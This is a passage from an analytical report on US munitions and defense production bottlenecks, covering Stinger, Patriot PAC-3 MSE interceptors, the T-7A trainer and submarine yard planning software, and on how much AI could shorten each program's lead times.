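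Production has continued to rise since then. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 PAC-3 MSE interceptors in 2025, up from a rate of about 550, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026). If Javelin also reaches its higher rate, the crisis money will probably be part of the reason. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that crisis money works, but slowly. A country that starts spending when a war begins should expect most of the extra missiles several years later.

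The Pentagon had reached a similar conclusion in 1982, when it ran an exercise called Proud Saber 83 to test its mobilization plans and found that a six-month surge "would yield only a negligible increase in production". It blamed parts with long lead times, a shortage of specialized equipment, and subcontractors that were the only source of the components that limited the production rate. These problems existed before the mergers that followed the Cold War, which made them worse by cutting the number of aerospace and defense prime contractors from 51 to five.

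### What AI could have saved

AI that wrote contracts instantly would have saved at most 20 days on Stinger. It could save more in normal times, when a purchase can take months to put on contract, as Loidolt notes of the Tomahawk cruise missile. But in 2022 the Pentagon avoided most of that delay without AI by using emergency rules and letting Raytheon start before the two had agreed on a price.

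Redesigning obsolete parts is a better use for AI. To replace a chip that nobody makes anymore, engineers first work out what the old one did, sometimes from incomplete records. They then design a new one that fits the same space and connections. A factory makes it, technicians check that it survives heat, cold and the shock of launch, and the Army test-fires missiles that contain it. AI could do much of the first two steps, and simulation could catch some mistakes before manufacturing. AI could do much less to shorten manufacturing and testing. The Army's budget request for Stinger includes missiles for test flights, which verify that the production line is making them correctly.

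AI might have saved at most about three years. Production was supposed to resume in 2023, and deliveries slipped to mid-2026 at the earliest, so the three-year figure assumes that obsolete parts caused the entire slip and that AI would have removed all of it. The real saving would be smaller, because part of the redesign is making and testing hardware, and because finished missiles would have come some time after production resumed anyway.

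Rocket motors might have reduced the saving further. If the supplier could not have started before its March 2024 contract, a seeker that was ready in 2023 would have had to wait for a motor. But Raytheon may have ordered the motors late because the seeker was not ready, and then a faster redesign would also have brought the motor order forward. The public record does not show which explanation is right, and that matters more than how fast the AI can design a chip.

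AI could probably have helped more before 2022. For a missile that nobody is buying, software could check every part against manufacturers' notices and warn the Army years before a chip becomes unavailable. AI could also make engineering cheap enough to keep the missile's drawings up to date. These measures would partly substitute for a warm line, but they would not keep assemblers in practice or suppliers in business. To act on a warning, the Army would still have to pay for a lifetime buy or a round of tests when its stocks were full.

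The Pentagon often knows little about its sub-tier suppliers, the firms that provide a prime contractor's parts and materials, and it relies on special studies to identify them. AI could search contracts, shipping records and parts lists much faster than a team of analysts. However, a study from the 2010s of 35 important munitions found that 98% of the critical components in the second and third tiers of their supply chains came from a single or sole source, so a map of suppliers would show possible points of failure almost everywhere. Officials would learn more from knowing how much each supplier could make if orders doubled, and Loidolt recommends that contracts require firms to provide that information. Without it, an AI model's estimates of supplier capacity would be guesses.

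### Keeping a line warm, or starting again

Loidolt's main remedy is to fund production of selected munitions continuously, as part of military readiness, and to use foreign orders to fill the gaps. He also wants Congress to let the Pentagon stockpile slow-to-make materials before it has ordered the missiles that will use them. Some of this would be wasted if no war came, and he compares it to insurance.

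The Army's spending on Stinger has not been continuous, even since the invasion. The budget line that HigherGov tracks fell from $304 million in 2022 to $275,000 in 2023, and the request for 2026 was $506 million. Recent orders look steadier. In September 2025 the Army awarded Raytheon another $579 million, which extends production through 2031 (Army Recognition, *New US $580M Stinger order signals long-term commitment to allied air-defense resilience*, 2025). Under the European plan, the German firm Diehl Defence will make guidance sections and a plant in the Netherlands will assemble the missiles. Diehl has made Stinger parts before, so this too is partly a restart.

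The other way to deal with obsolete parts is to design a new missile around parts that firms still make. AI should help more with this than with restarting production, because there is more to design. The Army has been trying to replace Stinger since before the war, and Lockheed Martin and Raytheon are developing competing designs. In July 2026 GAO found that none of the program's critical technologies was fully mature, Breaking Defense reported. The next month the Army said it wanted to test additional designs in 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Army Widens Stinger Surface-To-Air Missile Replacement Search*).

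Production of a new missile also has to ramp up from a low rate. According to Task & Purpose, the Army has asked firms what it would cost to build 11,000 of the replacements over ten years, and told them to assume 200 in fiscal year 2028. At that initial rate, it would take 15 years to build as many missiles as the United States has given Ukraine.

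## The Patriot interceptor: rocket motors, seekers and the slow approval of suppliers

Of the four missiles Loidolt compared, the PAC-3 MSE had the best-prepared production line. Its output more than doubled but still fell far short of wartime use. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 interceptors in 2025. In five weeks of fighting Iran in early 2026, the United States and its partners fired at least 1,700 Patriot interceptors, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI).

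Patriot is the US Army's main defense against ballistic missiles in the last part of their flight, and the PAC-3 MSE is its newest interceptor. It destroys a target by ramming it, which Lockheed Martin's *PAC-3 MSE Fast Facts* (2026) calls "hit-to-kill". A radar seeker in the nose tracks the target. A solid rocket motor that burns in two pulses propels the interceptor, and guidance software moves the control surfaces that steer it. The Army budgeted about $3.9 million for each interceptor in fiscal year 2026, according to Army Recognition's *US Army multiplies PAC-3 MSE missile production by four*.

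Before 2022 Lockheed Martin planned to make 500 Patriot interceptors a year. The fiscal 2026 budget papers list a maximum production rate of 550 a year, and the company now aims for 2,000 a year by the end of 2030. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a CSIS analysis by Mark Cancian and Chris Park, says that existing tooling and facilities could already support a surge to 2,000. This claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier maximum of 550 and with the new facilities the company is building, though it might be true of final assembly alone.

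### Nine months of war

The size of the American stockpile is secret. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* estimates it from budget documents by adding up deliveries since 2005 and subtracting the interceptors fired in training and earlier campaigns or given to Ukraine.

| Date | Estimated US stock of Patriot interceptors |
|---|---|
| Before the war, February 2026 | 2,330 |
| Ceasefire, April 2026 | 900 to 1,270 |
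| After fighting resumed, late July 2026 | 759 to 827 |
| November 10, 2026 | About 780, a third of the prewar stock |

The April row is based on a CSIS estimate that US forces fired 1,060 to 1,430 interceptors in the 39-day campaign, as reported by *Media Monitor* (2026). The July figures come from Task & Purpose's *It could take the US military 3 years to restock*. Three people familiar with Pentagon data told Winkie and Cohen of CNN that those figures were close to the government's own. The 780 in the last row is rougher and leaves out new deliveries. It is based on Cancian and Park's November update in *Munition Inventories* (2026), which estimated that two-thirds of the prewar stock was gone, as reported in J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026).

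They concluded that the United States had enough munitions to fight Iran again, but that a war with China was a "great concern". The prewar stock of interceptors was already too small for a war with China. In August a US defense official and a NATO official described interceptor stocks in Europe as "beyond critical", according to PBS News' *AP exclusive* (2026). President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran in July for lack of interceptors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026).

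At the 2025 production rate, replacing 1,700 interceptors takes 2 years and 9 months. At 2,000 a year, it would take about 10 months. The coalition fired interceptors fastest in the first days of the war. FPRI estimates that it fired 225 a day for four days, a total of 900, or about 17 months of production at the 2025 rate.

These sums assume that every new missile refills the coalition's stocks, but 17 or 18 other countries use Patriot, and about half of each year's output goes abroad. If the United States keeps 325 of the 650 missiles Lockheed Martin now makes each year, replacing the roughly 1,500 that US forces had used by July would take more than four and a half years. The American share may be even smaller, as Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) cites a CSIS figure of 172 deliveries to the United States in fiscal 2026.

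CSIS expects a faster recovery than that because a much larger order is supposed to arrive. The Pentagon requested 3,203 interceptors for fiscal 2027, and Cancian and Park project the first deliveries in May 2029. In July Cancian told Task & Purpose that refilling the stock would take a little more than three years, or less if the White House made allies wait. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, expected it to take much longer than three years.

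### What fills the months

A missile's lead time depends on the starting point used. Cancian and Park count from when Congress provides the money. In their example, the air-launched cruise missile JASSM, the total is 53 months: 6 for the Pentagon to sign a contract, 36 more until the first missile arrives, and another 11 for the rest of the year's batch.

Published figures for the PAC-3 MSE vary for the same reason. FPRI gives 24 months for the missile and 30 for its motor. Army Recognition gives 34 to 36 months for the fiscal 2026 batch, but the same article lists a contract in December 2025 and first deliveries in May 2028, which are 29 months apart. Burger's figure of 42 months is for completing a whole contract. CSIS's range of 25 to 51 months covers the Pentagon's high-end missiles as a group.

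A motor can take six months longer than the missile it belongs to, so the Army pays for motors and seekers early, from a separate budget line that HigherGov's *MSE Missile* describes. If it ordered everything on the same day, the motor would delay the missile.

The work itself goes roughly as follows:

1. Ordering materials: the motor maker orders a case, a nozzle, insulation, an igniter and the 10 to 12 ingredients of the propellant. Some nozzles take seven to ten months to arrive, and energetics can take a year, according to the software firm Govini in Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch* (2026).
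2. Mixing and casting: workers blend ammonium perchlorate, which supplies oxygen, with aluminum powder, which burns, and a liquid rubber that binds them. They pour the mixture into the insulated case around a core that leaves a channel down the middle.
3. Hardening: the filled case sits in an oven for days or weeks while the rubber sets. Too much heat can strain the propellant and crack it.
4. X-ray inspection: inspectors look for cracks, bubbles and gaps between the propellant and the case. A crack gives the flame more surface to burn, and the motor can burst.
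5. Test firing: technicians fire a few motors from a batch on a stand. This destroys them, so the makers test samples and hold the rest until the results are in.
6. Seeker: Boeing meanwhile assembles the radar and its electronics, and tests them in heat, cold and vibration.
7. Final assembly: Lockheed Martin joins the parts in Camden, Arkansas, and checks the complete missile.

FPRI attributes the long lead times to the slow hardening of propellant and the years it takes to qualify a new supplier. Hardening can't be the main reason, because it takes only a few weeks of the 30-month lead time. An ordinary order for an approved design also doesn't have to wait for a new supplier to qualify.

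Most of the lead time is probably spent waiting in a queue. According to CSIS, manufacturing lead times for missiles used to be about 24 months and grew to 36 or more as orders outgrew capacity. Propellant takes no longer to set than it did before, so the extra year is time spent in the queue, as some of the original 24 months probably was.

### One seeker plant, two motor makers

Boeing makes every PAC-3 MSE seeker at one plant in Huntsville, Alabama. It produced about 650 to 700 in 2025, barely more than the 620 missiles Lockheed Martin delivered. In October 2025 Boeing received $2.7 billion in contracts for up to 750 seekers a year through 2030, according to Defense Archives' *Pentagon seeks over 300% increase in PAC-3 MSE production from Lockheed Martin*. That rate would have limited output to 750 missiles a year, however fast Lockheed Martin could assemble them, so the Pentagon signed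 a framework agreement with Boeing in April 2026 to triple seeker production. Three times the 2025 rate is 1,950 to 2,100 seekers a year, just about enough for the 2030 target, with almost none to spare for rejects. The Army began looking for a second seeker supplier in June 2025.

The United States had six makers of solid rocket motors in the mid-1990s and now has two large ones, L3Harris and Northrop Grumman. L3Harris makes motors for the Patriot interceptor, the THAAD interceptor (a longer-range defense against ballistic missiles), the Tomahawk and the Standard Missile family. The Pentagon wants more of all of these at once. It expects about 2,100 air and missile defense interceptors of all types in 2027, while production goals add up to roughly 5,000 a year, according to SpaceNews' *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck*.

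In the CSIS report *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense*, Rumbaugh and Karako see promise in eight newer motor makers but caution that many have not yet shown they can produce large batches. Two of the newcomers, X-Bow and Ursa Major, helped pay for the report. L3Harris's chief executive, Chris Kubasik, has the opposite interest. He argues that new motor makers would not help much, because they would "call the same people" for nozzles, igniters and cases and go to the back of the line.

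Kubasik has a point about the ingredients, since American Pacific Corporation is the only American producer of ammonium perchlorate. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, described the same dependence years ago in *Evaluating Solid Rocket Motor Industrial*. Demand for propellant fell from 20 million pounds a year to 5 million after the space shuttle retired in 2011, according to Breaking Defense's *Fixing the Achilles’ heel of air-and-missile defense with solid rocket motors* (2026), so for a long time a second producer would have had few customers. American Pacific announced a $100 million expansion in 2025, which will raise output but leave the country with one source.

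Helicon Chemical, a small firm in Orlando, wants to become the second source of HTPB-45M, a common type of binder, the liquid rubber in the propellant. Its chief executive told Breaking Defense that after it receives funding, Helicon will need 18 months to two years to qualify its production and start supplying customers. In January 2026, a promised $15 million Pentagon contract was stalled in a budget dispute, and the firm was considering layoffs.

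Rocket motor makers can't easily switch suppliers, even for the same chemical. Andy Davis of Nammo, a Norwegian motor maker, gave aluminum powder as an example. A propellant's ingredients are balanced so that it burns at the right speed and has the right strength, and powder from another factory can upset that balance. The maker then has to reformulate and requalify the propellant, then possibly requalify the motor, and possibly the missile. In 2025, Nammo learned that the only supplier of one of its ingredients was going out of business.

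An accident can have the same effect. In October 2025 an explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems in Tennessee killed 16 people and leveled a building. The company supplied the two big American rocket motor makers, as well as Nammo.

### Agreements, contracts and money

The target of 2,000 interceptors a year comes from a framework agreement that Lockheed Martin reached with the Pentagon in January 2026, according to FPRI. The seven-year agreement gives the company a reason to build factories because it now knows how many missiles the government hopes to buy, but like the other framework agreements, it doesn't fund any purchases.

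Congress has taken some of the steps needed to fund the plan. Its fiscal 2026 spending bill let the Pentagon sign multiyear contracts for eight kinds of munitions, including the PAC-3 MSE. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested 3,203 interceptors, but 2,936 of them, or 92%, depend on a separate reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. As of August 2026, Congress had not passed that bill, and CSIS considered its prospects unclear. Without it, the request falls to 267 interceptors, fewer than the 341 the Pentagon requested the year before.

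The contracts have moved faster than the budget. In April the Pentagon awarded Lockheed Martin $4.76 billion, of which 94% came from foreign buyers. In July it raised the total to as much as $58.6 billion, but the price is not settled and much of that sum depends on what future Congresses provide. Lockheed Martin has committed more than $9 billion to expanding its capacity.

Cancian and Park write that "the problem today isn't money; it's time", since both parties support buying more munitions. Their CSIS colleagues who studied the framework agreements are less confident about Congress. Both views can be right, because the date of funding determines when an order joins the queue, but extra money after that does little to speed up that order. If Congress provides the fiscal 2027 money six months late, the May 2029 deliveries will probably slip to about November 2029.

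### What AI could shorten

The table breaks down the 30 months for a motor, and the seeker and assembly work around it, by kind of time. The figures are my rough guesses based on the waits above, and any of them could be off by more than a factor of two.

| Kind of time | Examples | Months | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought | Planning, purchase orders, review of test results, approval paperwork | 2 | Most of it |
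| Labor | Lining cases, wiring seekers, final assembly | 2 | Write instructions and catch mistakes |
| Machine time | Mixing, hardening, X-rays, test firing, seeker tests | 3 | Tune settings and read images |
| Queueing | Waiting for ingredients, nozzles, a free mixer or test stand | 23 | Predict shortages and schedule better |

If AI did the thinking ten times faster, the motor would arrive in 28.2 months instead of 30, a saving of 1.8 months. If the thinking actually takes six months, the saving would be 5.4 months. Under the table's split, cutting the queue by a fifth would save 4.6 months, so the queue deserves more attention than the paperwork.

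But AI scheduling can only remove some kinds of waiting. Better planning can keep a finished motor case from sitting idle because someone forgot to order igniters, but if customers have ordered more missiles than the factories can make, a new schedule only changes who waits. For example, earlier Pentagon budgets showed no American THAAD deliveries until April 2027, but newer ones show them throughout 2026, apparently because the Pentagon moved American orders ahead of allies' orders.

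The lead time for a Patriot interceptor is mostly time spent waiting behind earlier orders, so raising the production rate would shorten it. FPRI counts allied orders for more than 4,300 rounds, about seven years of work at the 2025 rate. Adding the 3,203 in the American request would bring the queue to about 7,500, which would take nearly four years to fill even at 2,000 a year.

The best recent results in motor production came from fairly ordinary investments. L3Harris paid for new tooling at a supplier of motor cases, and the supplier's monthly output rose by 1,000%. Tooling and fixtures at a nozzle supplier helped raise its capacity by 350%. L3Harris did not give the starting numbers, so the increases may be small in absolute terms. Anduril, a newer defense firm, noticed that one of its nozzle suppliers already had machines for winding composite materials, taught it to make motor cases,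 and has fired motors that use those cases. None of the executives who described these gains to Breaking Defense credited AI.

3D printing is at an earlier stage. Ursa Major prints metal motor parts from powder in Ohio and planned to begin qualifying its motors in 2026. The Pentagon has awarded $25 million for prototype production of printed motor cases. Printing could remove the wait for a scarce part, but a printed case must pass the same kind of tests as any other new part before it goes into a Patriot.

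AI could plausibly help with inspection, which Rumbaugh and Karako list among the constraints. Software that reads X-ray images would speed up inspection if inspectors are scarce, but not if X-ray machines are. AI could also search for propellants that harden faster or use only ingredients with several suppliers. Putting any such propellant in an existing missile would require the requalification that Davis described, so the search makes more sense for a new motor, which has to go through those tests anyway.

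Software has already been used to look for weak suppliers. Govini's chief executive said that Accurate Energetic Systems had shown up as a risk in the firm's data before the explosion. Such warnings, like those about obsolete chips, help only if someone pays to act on them.

AI may do more for the stockpile by reducing how many interceptors crews fire. FPRI argues for better sensors and stricter rules on what to shoot at, and reports that Ukrainian advisers in the Gulf saw coalition batteries fire eight interceptors at a single Iranian drone. A PAC-3 MSE costs over a hundred times as much as such a drone. CSIS thinks US forces rarely did this themselves, though Gulf states may have. If better fire-control software had let the coalition use a quarter fewer interceptors in those five weeks, it would have saved 425, about eight months of production at the 2025 rate. But the software might hold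 back a shot that turns out to be needed, and crews facing a ballistic missile have good reason to fire an extra interceptor.

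## The T-7A trainer jet: fast digital design, slow testing

Stinger and the Patriot interceptor were existing designs, so most of their delays came from parts, suppliers and factories. The T-7A Red Hawk, the US Air Force's new training jet, is a better test of what happens when something new is designed quickly. Boeing went from a firm concept to a first flight in about three years. The Air Force signed the contract in September 2018 and expected to be using the jet in 2024, but it now plans on fall 2027.

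Boeing designed and tested the T-7A in linked computer models before and during its construction, a method called digital engineering. A three-dimensional model replaced paper drawings as the reference for the design, according to Aviation Week. Designers could see how an aerodynamic change would affect the cost of building and maintaining the jet.

The T-7A program shows what happens to the rest of a schedule when design time shrinks for any reason. It is not evidence of how good AI is at design, because the first T-7As flew in 2016, long before AI could do much engineering.

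### What Boeing gained

The three-year figure comes from Boeing. *Computer screen to first flight in three years* (Jackson, 2020), an article written for the company, gives it as 36 months and also reports 80% fewer assembly hours, software development in half the time, and a 75% increase in "first-time quality". In GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023), Boeing officials give the same 80% figure but put the gain in production quality at 50%. Neither source gives the baseline in enough detail to check these figures.

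Much of the saving in assembly comes from avoiding drilling. Workers normally drill holes for tens of thousands of fasteners by hand as they fit an aircraft together. For the T-7A, suppliers deliver parts with the holes already drilled in the right places. Boeing estimates that this cuts drilling mistakes by about 98%. In 2021 workers joined the front and rear of a fuselage in under 30 minutes, 95% less time than usual, according to a company announcement carried by ASDNews (2021).

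Digital design did little to shorten the schedule. The Air Force ordered five test jets in 2018, and Boeing delivered the last two in late 2024. The jet takes a fifth of the usual hours to assemble, but Boeing still has to wait for parts.

The 36 months cover two prototypes that Boeing built to compete for the contract. These first flew in late 2016, and the Air Force chose a winner nearly two years later, after delays over funding and priorities. If AI had designed the prototypes in three months, Boeing would probably have waited longer for the contract.

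The prototypes also differed from the aircraft the Air Force bought. In *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) calls them "substantially different" from the five test jets and says it will not use the prototypes' data in its final evaluation.

People involved disagree about how digital the program is. Boeing says the jet followed a "digital thread", but GAO found that the program uses a digital model and has no plan for a digital thread or a digital twin. "The Air Force has no digital anything for the T-7," a person with direct knowledge of the program said in Breaking Defense's *Inside the secret struggles of the Air Force's T-7 Red Hawk* (2026). Rodney Stevens, the Air Force official in charge of training aircraft, replied that the digital tools had sped up design and helped predict results. Both statements could be true if most of the data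 stayed inside Boeing.

### Nine years from contract to first use

The earlier dates in this table come from Jackson, DOT&E and Janes (2021). The current ones come from GAO, Breaking Defense, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *T-7 Red Hawk Moves into Production with $219M Contract to Boeing* and, for the last row, MiGFlug's *T-7A Full-Rate Production Slips to 2029* (2026).

| Milestone | Earlier plan | Actual or current date |
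|---|---|---|
| Decision to start production | April–June 2022 | April 23, 2026 |
| First operational use, with 14 jets | 2024 | Fall 2027 |
| Most developmental testing complete | July–September 2026 | April 2028 |
| Decision on full-rate production | September 2025 | January 2029 |

The Air Force may not be able to declare the jet ready in fall 2027 as planned. GAO expects operational testing of the jet's initial capabilities to finish by April 2028, several months later. The first student pilots are due to fly it in spring 2028, which a government source told Breaking Defense was realistic "if all the stars and moons align".

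Even so, nine years from contract to first use would be shorter than the average of over 12 years for major programs. Digital design may explain some of the difference, but the T-7A is also a fairly modest aircraft. It has one engine, of a type that already powers the Navy's F/A-18 Hornet, and it doesn't have to survive combat. The Air Force had expected the digital process to save only "months", according to Aviation Week.

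### What the tests found

The ejection seat caused some of the longest delays. When a pilot ejects, an explosive cord blows a hole in the canopy, small rockets push the seat out, and software controls when the parachute opens. In 2016, the year the prototypes flew, the Air Force extended its 5% limit on the chance of an incapacitating injury to moderate injuries such as concussion. The T-7A's system did not meet the new standard, and in 2023 the Air Force still would not let its own pilots fly the test jets.

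To test the seat, technicians fix a cockpit to a sled on rails, strap in mannequins fitted with sensors, propel the sled to flying speed and fire the seats. In April 2025 a redesigned canopy system and a new seat sequencer passed such a test at 450 knots, with both light and heavy mannequins (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, *T-7A Red Hawk Completes Successful Escape System Sled Test*). The final sled test, at 550 knots, came only in November 2026 (Comoglio, 2026, *US Air Force Completes Final T-7A Red Hawk Escape System Sled Test*). Better simulation might have exposed the injury risk earlier and helped engineers choose the timing of the sequence. They would still have had to blow up canopies, because it is hard to compute with confidence how the glass breaks and how a body moves in a 550-knot wind.

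The jet also rocked from side to side at high angles of attack, when its nose points well above its direction of travel. In this "wing rock", one wing starts to lose lift and drops, then recovers as the other wing drops. In December 2020 Jackson quoted a Boeing test pilot as saying there had been "no surprises" on the first flight. Six months later the Air Force named wing rock as one reason for delaying the production decision.

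Boeing tried a software fix in digital models, loaded it onto a jet and, after several flights, considered the problem solved, according to Aviation Week's *T-7A ‘Wing Rock’ Fixed, But Production Delays Continue*. The fix may well have worked for the cases Boeing flew. But DOT&E still listed high angles of attack as a safety issue in 2025, and the jet was still in high angle-of-attack testing when the Air Force approved production, according to Jackson (2026), in *T-7A Red Hawk cleared for low-rate initial production*. Airflow that breaks away from a wing is turbulent and hard to simulate. A better model could have revealed the problem sooner, but Boeing would still have needed flight tests to check that the model hadn't missed anything.

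Simulation would hardly have helped with the program's parts problems. Shortages slowed the program in 2021, and in 2026 mechanics were still taking parts from some jets to keep others flying. Boeing also failed to get its suppliers to provide data on some parts whose failure could kill a pilot. As a result, the Air Force expects the first 82 jets to carry a "serious" airworthiness risk, the second-highest level. AI can't fill in the missing data because nobody took the measurements, so officials will have to go to individual manufacturers and check how they made the parts.

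The T-7A also could not fly in the rain as of June 2026 because its outside access panels didn't seal properly. During tests in a climate chamber, the Air Force had to tape up the aircraft. A digital model in which every panel fits perfectly has no leaks, so this kind of fault turns up in physical testing.

Today's AI could have helped most directly with software. GAO lists late software as one of three main causes of the latest testing delay, and Boeing expects to need five more releases before the jet is usable for training. AI agents can write and check code quickly, but a change to the software that moves the control surfaces can alter how the jet flies, so test pilots may need to repeat earlier flights.

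### Two weeks in the air

Time in the air seems to explain little of why the T-7A's testing has been slow. By June 2026, nearly eight years after winning the contract, Boeing had flown a little over 344 hours of tests, equal to about two weeks of continuous flight. In fiscal year 2024, the Air Force flew its test jets for 46.9 hours over 46 missions, according to DOT&E.

Work between flights took up the rest of the time. Test pilots fly "test points", each a set combination of speed, height and maneuver. They begin with the gentle ones, and engineers compare the measurements with predictions before clearing the next step. On the T-7A the engineers fell behind, so pilots ran short of points they were allowed to fly. GAO lists this extra analysis and a lack of flyable aircraft as the other two main causes of delay.

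AI can do the analysis involved in testing. The government's developmental testing began in December 2023, and most of it should end in April 2028, 52 months later. If a third of that time is analysis on the critical path (an invented share) and AI does it ten times faster, testing would finish about 16 months sooner without dropping any flights. This is probably the best argument that AI could speed up a program like this one. The saving would shrink if the jets were grounded for lack of spare parts, as some already had been.

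### What a model leaves out

A computer model contains the physics its makers put into it. Wind tunnel tests check whether they got the airflow right, at least for a small copy of the aircraft in steady conditions. Flight tests check the real aircraft, with its full weight, vibration, software and pilot. In a live firing, the seeker, motor, fuze and warhead must all work within the same few minutes, against a target that may not behave as expected.

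Engineers check a model by comparing its predictions with such measurements. If the two agree at 400 and 500 knots, the model is probably good at 450, but it may be wrong at 600 because air can behave differently at that speed. Before officials rely on a model in a weapon test, they "accredit" it, or approve it for one particular use. An official from the Pentagon's test office told GAO that, for a launcher meant to shoot down drones and cruise missiles, the Army had used a model of one subsystem in a way that nobody had accredited. By November 2025 the Army was working to update the accreditation.

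Physical tests depend on models too. The Air Force would need 59 ejections in a row without an injury to show, by ejections alone and with 95% confidence, that the chance of injury is below 5% (0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05). The T-7A's seat had to pass five qualification sled tests, with two ejections in each. Ten ejections without an injury would be weak evidence on their own, since a seat that injured one pilot in five would pass all ten about 11% of the time. Sensors in the mannequins provide the missing evidence by recording forces, from which engineers can estimate the risk of injury even when nothing breaks.

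Few sites can host such tests, and the equipment for them is also scarce. The Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile program lost four months, largely because the old aircraft that support its flight tests were often out of service. The program had made nine test flights since October 2024 and needed 27 more before September 2027, which would require flying at least twice as often.

Faster design could make these queues much worse. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with tests arriving at random and varying in length, the average wait is:

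wait = length of a test × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time the range is busy. If a test takes a week and the range is busy 45% of the time, the average wait is about six days. If AI helps firms produce twice as many prototypes, the range is busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to nine weeks. Real ranges book tests in advance, which shortens the waits somewhat, but they also give priority to urgent programs, so other programs wait even longer.

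### AI in place of slow simulations

Engineers can now train an AI model to imitate a physics simulation. They run the ordinary simulation on many shapes, and the AI model learns to predict the result for a new shape without working through the equations. As an invented example, suppose an ordinary airflow simulation takes ten hours and the trained model takes ten seconds. Engineers could then try 3,600 shapes in the time one used to take. If training required 1,000 ordinary simulations, the model would save time overall once they wanted to try more than about 1,000 shapes.

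An AI model can make predictions thousands of times faster than the simulations it is trained on, but its errors add to theirs. If the AI model is up to 3% off from the simulation, and the simulation is up to 5% off from the wind tunnel, the prediction could be about 8% off from reality. More simulations can reduce the 3% error but not the 5% error. An AI model trained only on simulations that missed wing rock, for example, would miss it too. To reduce the 5% error, engineers need measurements, and the most useful ones come from the conditions that are hardest to test.

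So these models should help most with searching for a good design and choosing which physical tests to run. They might eventually justify fewer tests, for instance by showing that engineers would learn as much from four test points as from ten. The T-7A provides no evidence on whether they can, because the program has no fully digital prototype to test and doesn't plan to make one.

### The case for testing less

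The Air Force justifies accepting the T-7A early by pointing to the harm of waiting for test results. The T-38, which the T-7A replaces, is over 60 years old. Several T-38s have crashed, according to Forecast International's *Air Force's T-7 Trainer Delayed Another Year* (2024), and after another crash in May 2026 the Air Force grounded the fleet for a week. Brigadier General Matthew Leard, who handles plans for the training command, told Breaking Defense that the service had decided to "stop delaying the T-7 for capabilities the T-38 doesn't have". Waiting for a jet that can fly in the rain would have kept two to four pilots from being certified early, and he did not think the wait was worth that.

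The Air Force is limiting the risk by approving the first three production batches one at a time. It still plans to order 14 jets, then 23, 36 and 42 by fiscal year 2029. On that schedule, it could have ordered 115 jets, a third of the fleet, by the time the last developmental tests end in May 2029. Any fault those tests reveal may need fixing on jets already built. The training command also insisted on receiving its ground simulators early, although they had passed fewer than 30% of the checks on key benchmarks.

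The B-52 bomber's new engines are a more extreme example. The Air Force plans to start production with little or no developmental flight testing, according to GAO (2026). The Air Force analyzed the added risk in 2023 and accepted it, but that does not show that it had a model good enough to remove the risk. Since then, the cost has risen by about $3 billion and first use has slipped by more than 15 months. Both changes came before production, so correcting any faults found later would add to the cost.

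Testing less is easier to justify for weapons without a crew, and makers of cheap missiles use this argument to fly early. If a missile works 80% of the time instead of 95%, a buyer needs about 19% more of them to hit the same number of targets, which may be cheaper than another two years of tests. But this calculation holds only if missiles fail independently. If they all fail in heavy rain, buying more doesn't help in those conditions.

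Soldiers found the Army's augmented-reality headsets, now bound for storage, hard to wear, which is a shared flaw of this kind. Soldiers disliked the first version in operational tests, but the Army produced it anyway. It then built the second version without any operational test.

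## Submarine yards: AI planning software and the shortage of skilled workers

Digital design sped up the T-7A's engineering but not its testing. American submarine yards are trying software for production planning instead. In December 2025 the US Navy announced $448 million for the Shipbuilding Operating System, or Ship OS, which puts AI software from the data company Palantir into the yards and suppliers that build and repair nuclear submarines. Conditions for it look favorable because the Virginia-class attack submarine is a mature design, Congress has paid for more of them than the yards can finish, and AI is already good at planning.

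### What Ship OS does

A yard's information is scattered across purchasing systems, old databases, spreadsheets and emails. Ship OS copies the data into one place. Yards and suppliers keep their existing tools and the software adds a shared view on top of them, a Navy spokesperson said in *Navy Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal*. Ship OS then builds schedules, reviews materials and forecasts bottlenecks "weeks in advance". A manager should be able to see each hull under construction, how far behind it is and which supplies are coming, a Palantir executive said in DefenseScoop's *How the new Navy-Palantir ‘ShipOS’ partnership is informed by Project Maven* (2025).

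The first users are the country's two submarine builders, Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, along with three government yards that repair submarines. More than 100 suppliers will join them, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI* (2025).

Palantir's pay depends partly on results. The contract lasts two years, after which the Navy wants the yards and suppliers to find the software useful enough to pay for it themselves.

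### A thousand times faster, or 1.2 times

The first two rows of the table are pilot results from the U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025). The third is a goal reported in Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production*.

| Task | Before | With Ship OS | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a submarine schedule at Electric Boat | 160 hours of work | Under 10 minutes | At least 960 times |
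| Reviewing materials at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard | Weeks | Under an hour | Hundreds of times |
| Delivering a particular valve | 12 months | 10 months (goal) | 1.2 times |

Officials gave the valve as an example of the results that Palantir's pay would depend on. They did not name it, and there is no public sign yet that its delivery time has fallen.

The Navy did not report an earlier delivery date for any submarine. It also did not say how often Electric Boat makes such a schedule, or whether the ten-minute version was as good as the old one. For one planner, 160 hours is four weeks of work. Even if the whole yard had stood idle for those four weeks, saving them would shorten a nine-year build by less than 1%. The yard presumably kept working from the old schedule while planners prepared the new one, so the direct saving is even smaller.

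The results published in 2026 add little. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Deploys Artificial Intelligence System* describes the Navy's May 2026 shipbuilding plan, which repeats the two pilot figures. *Navy Shipbuilding Plan Signals Industrial Shift*, a summary of the same plan by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, mentions early reductions in planning time and production bottlenecks but again gives no delivery date.

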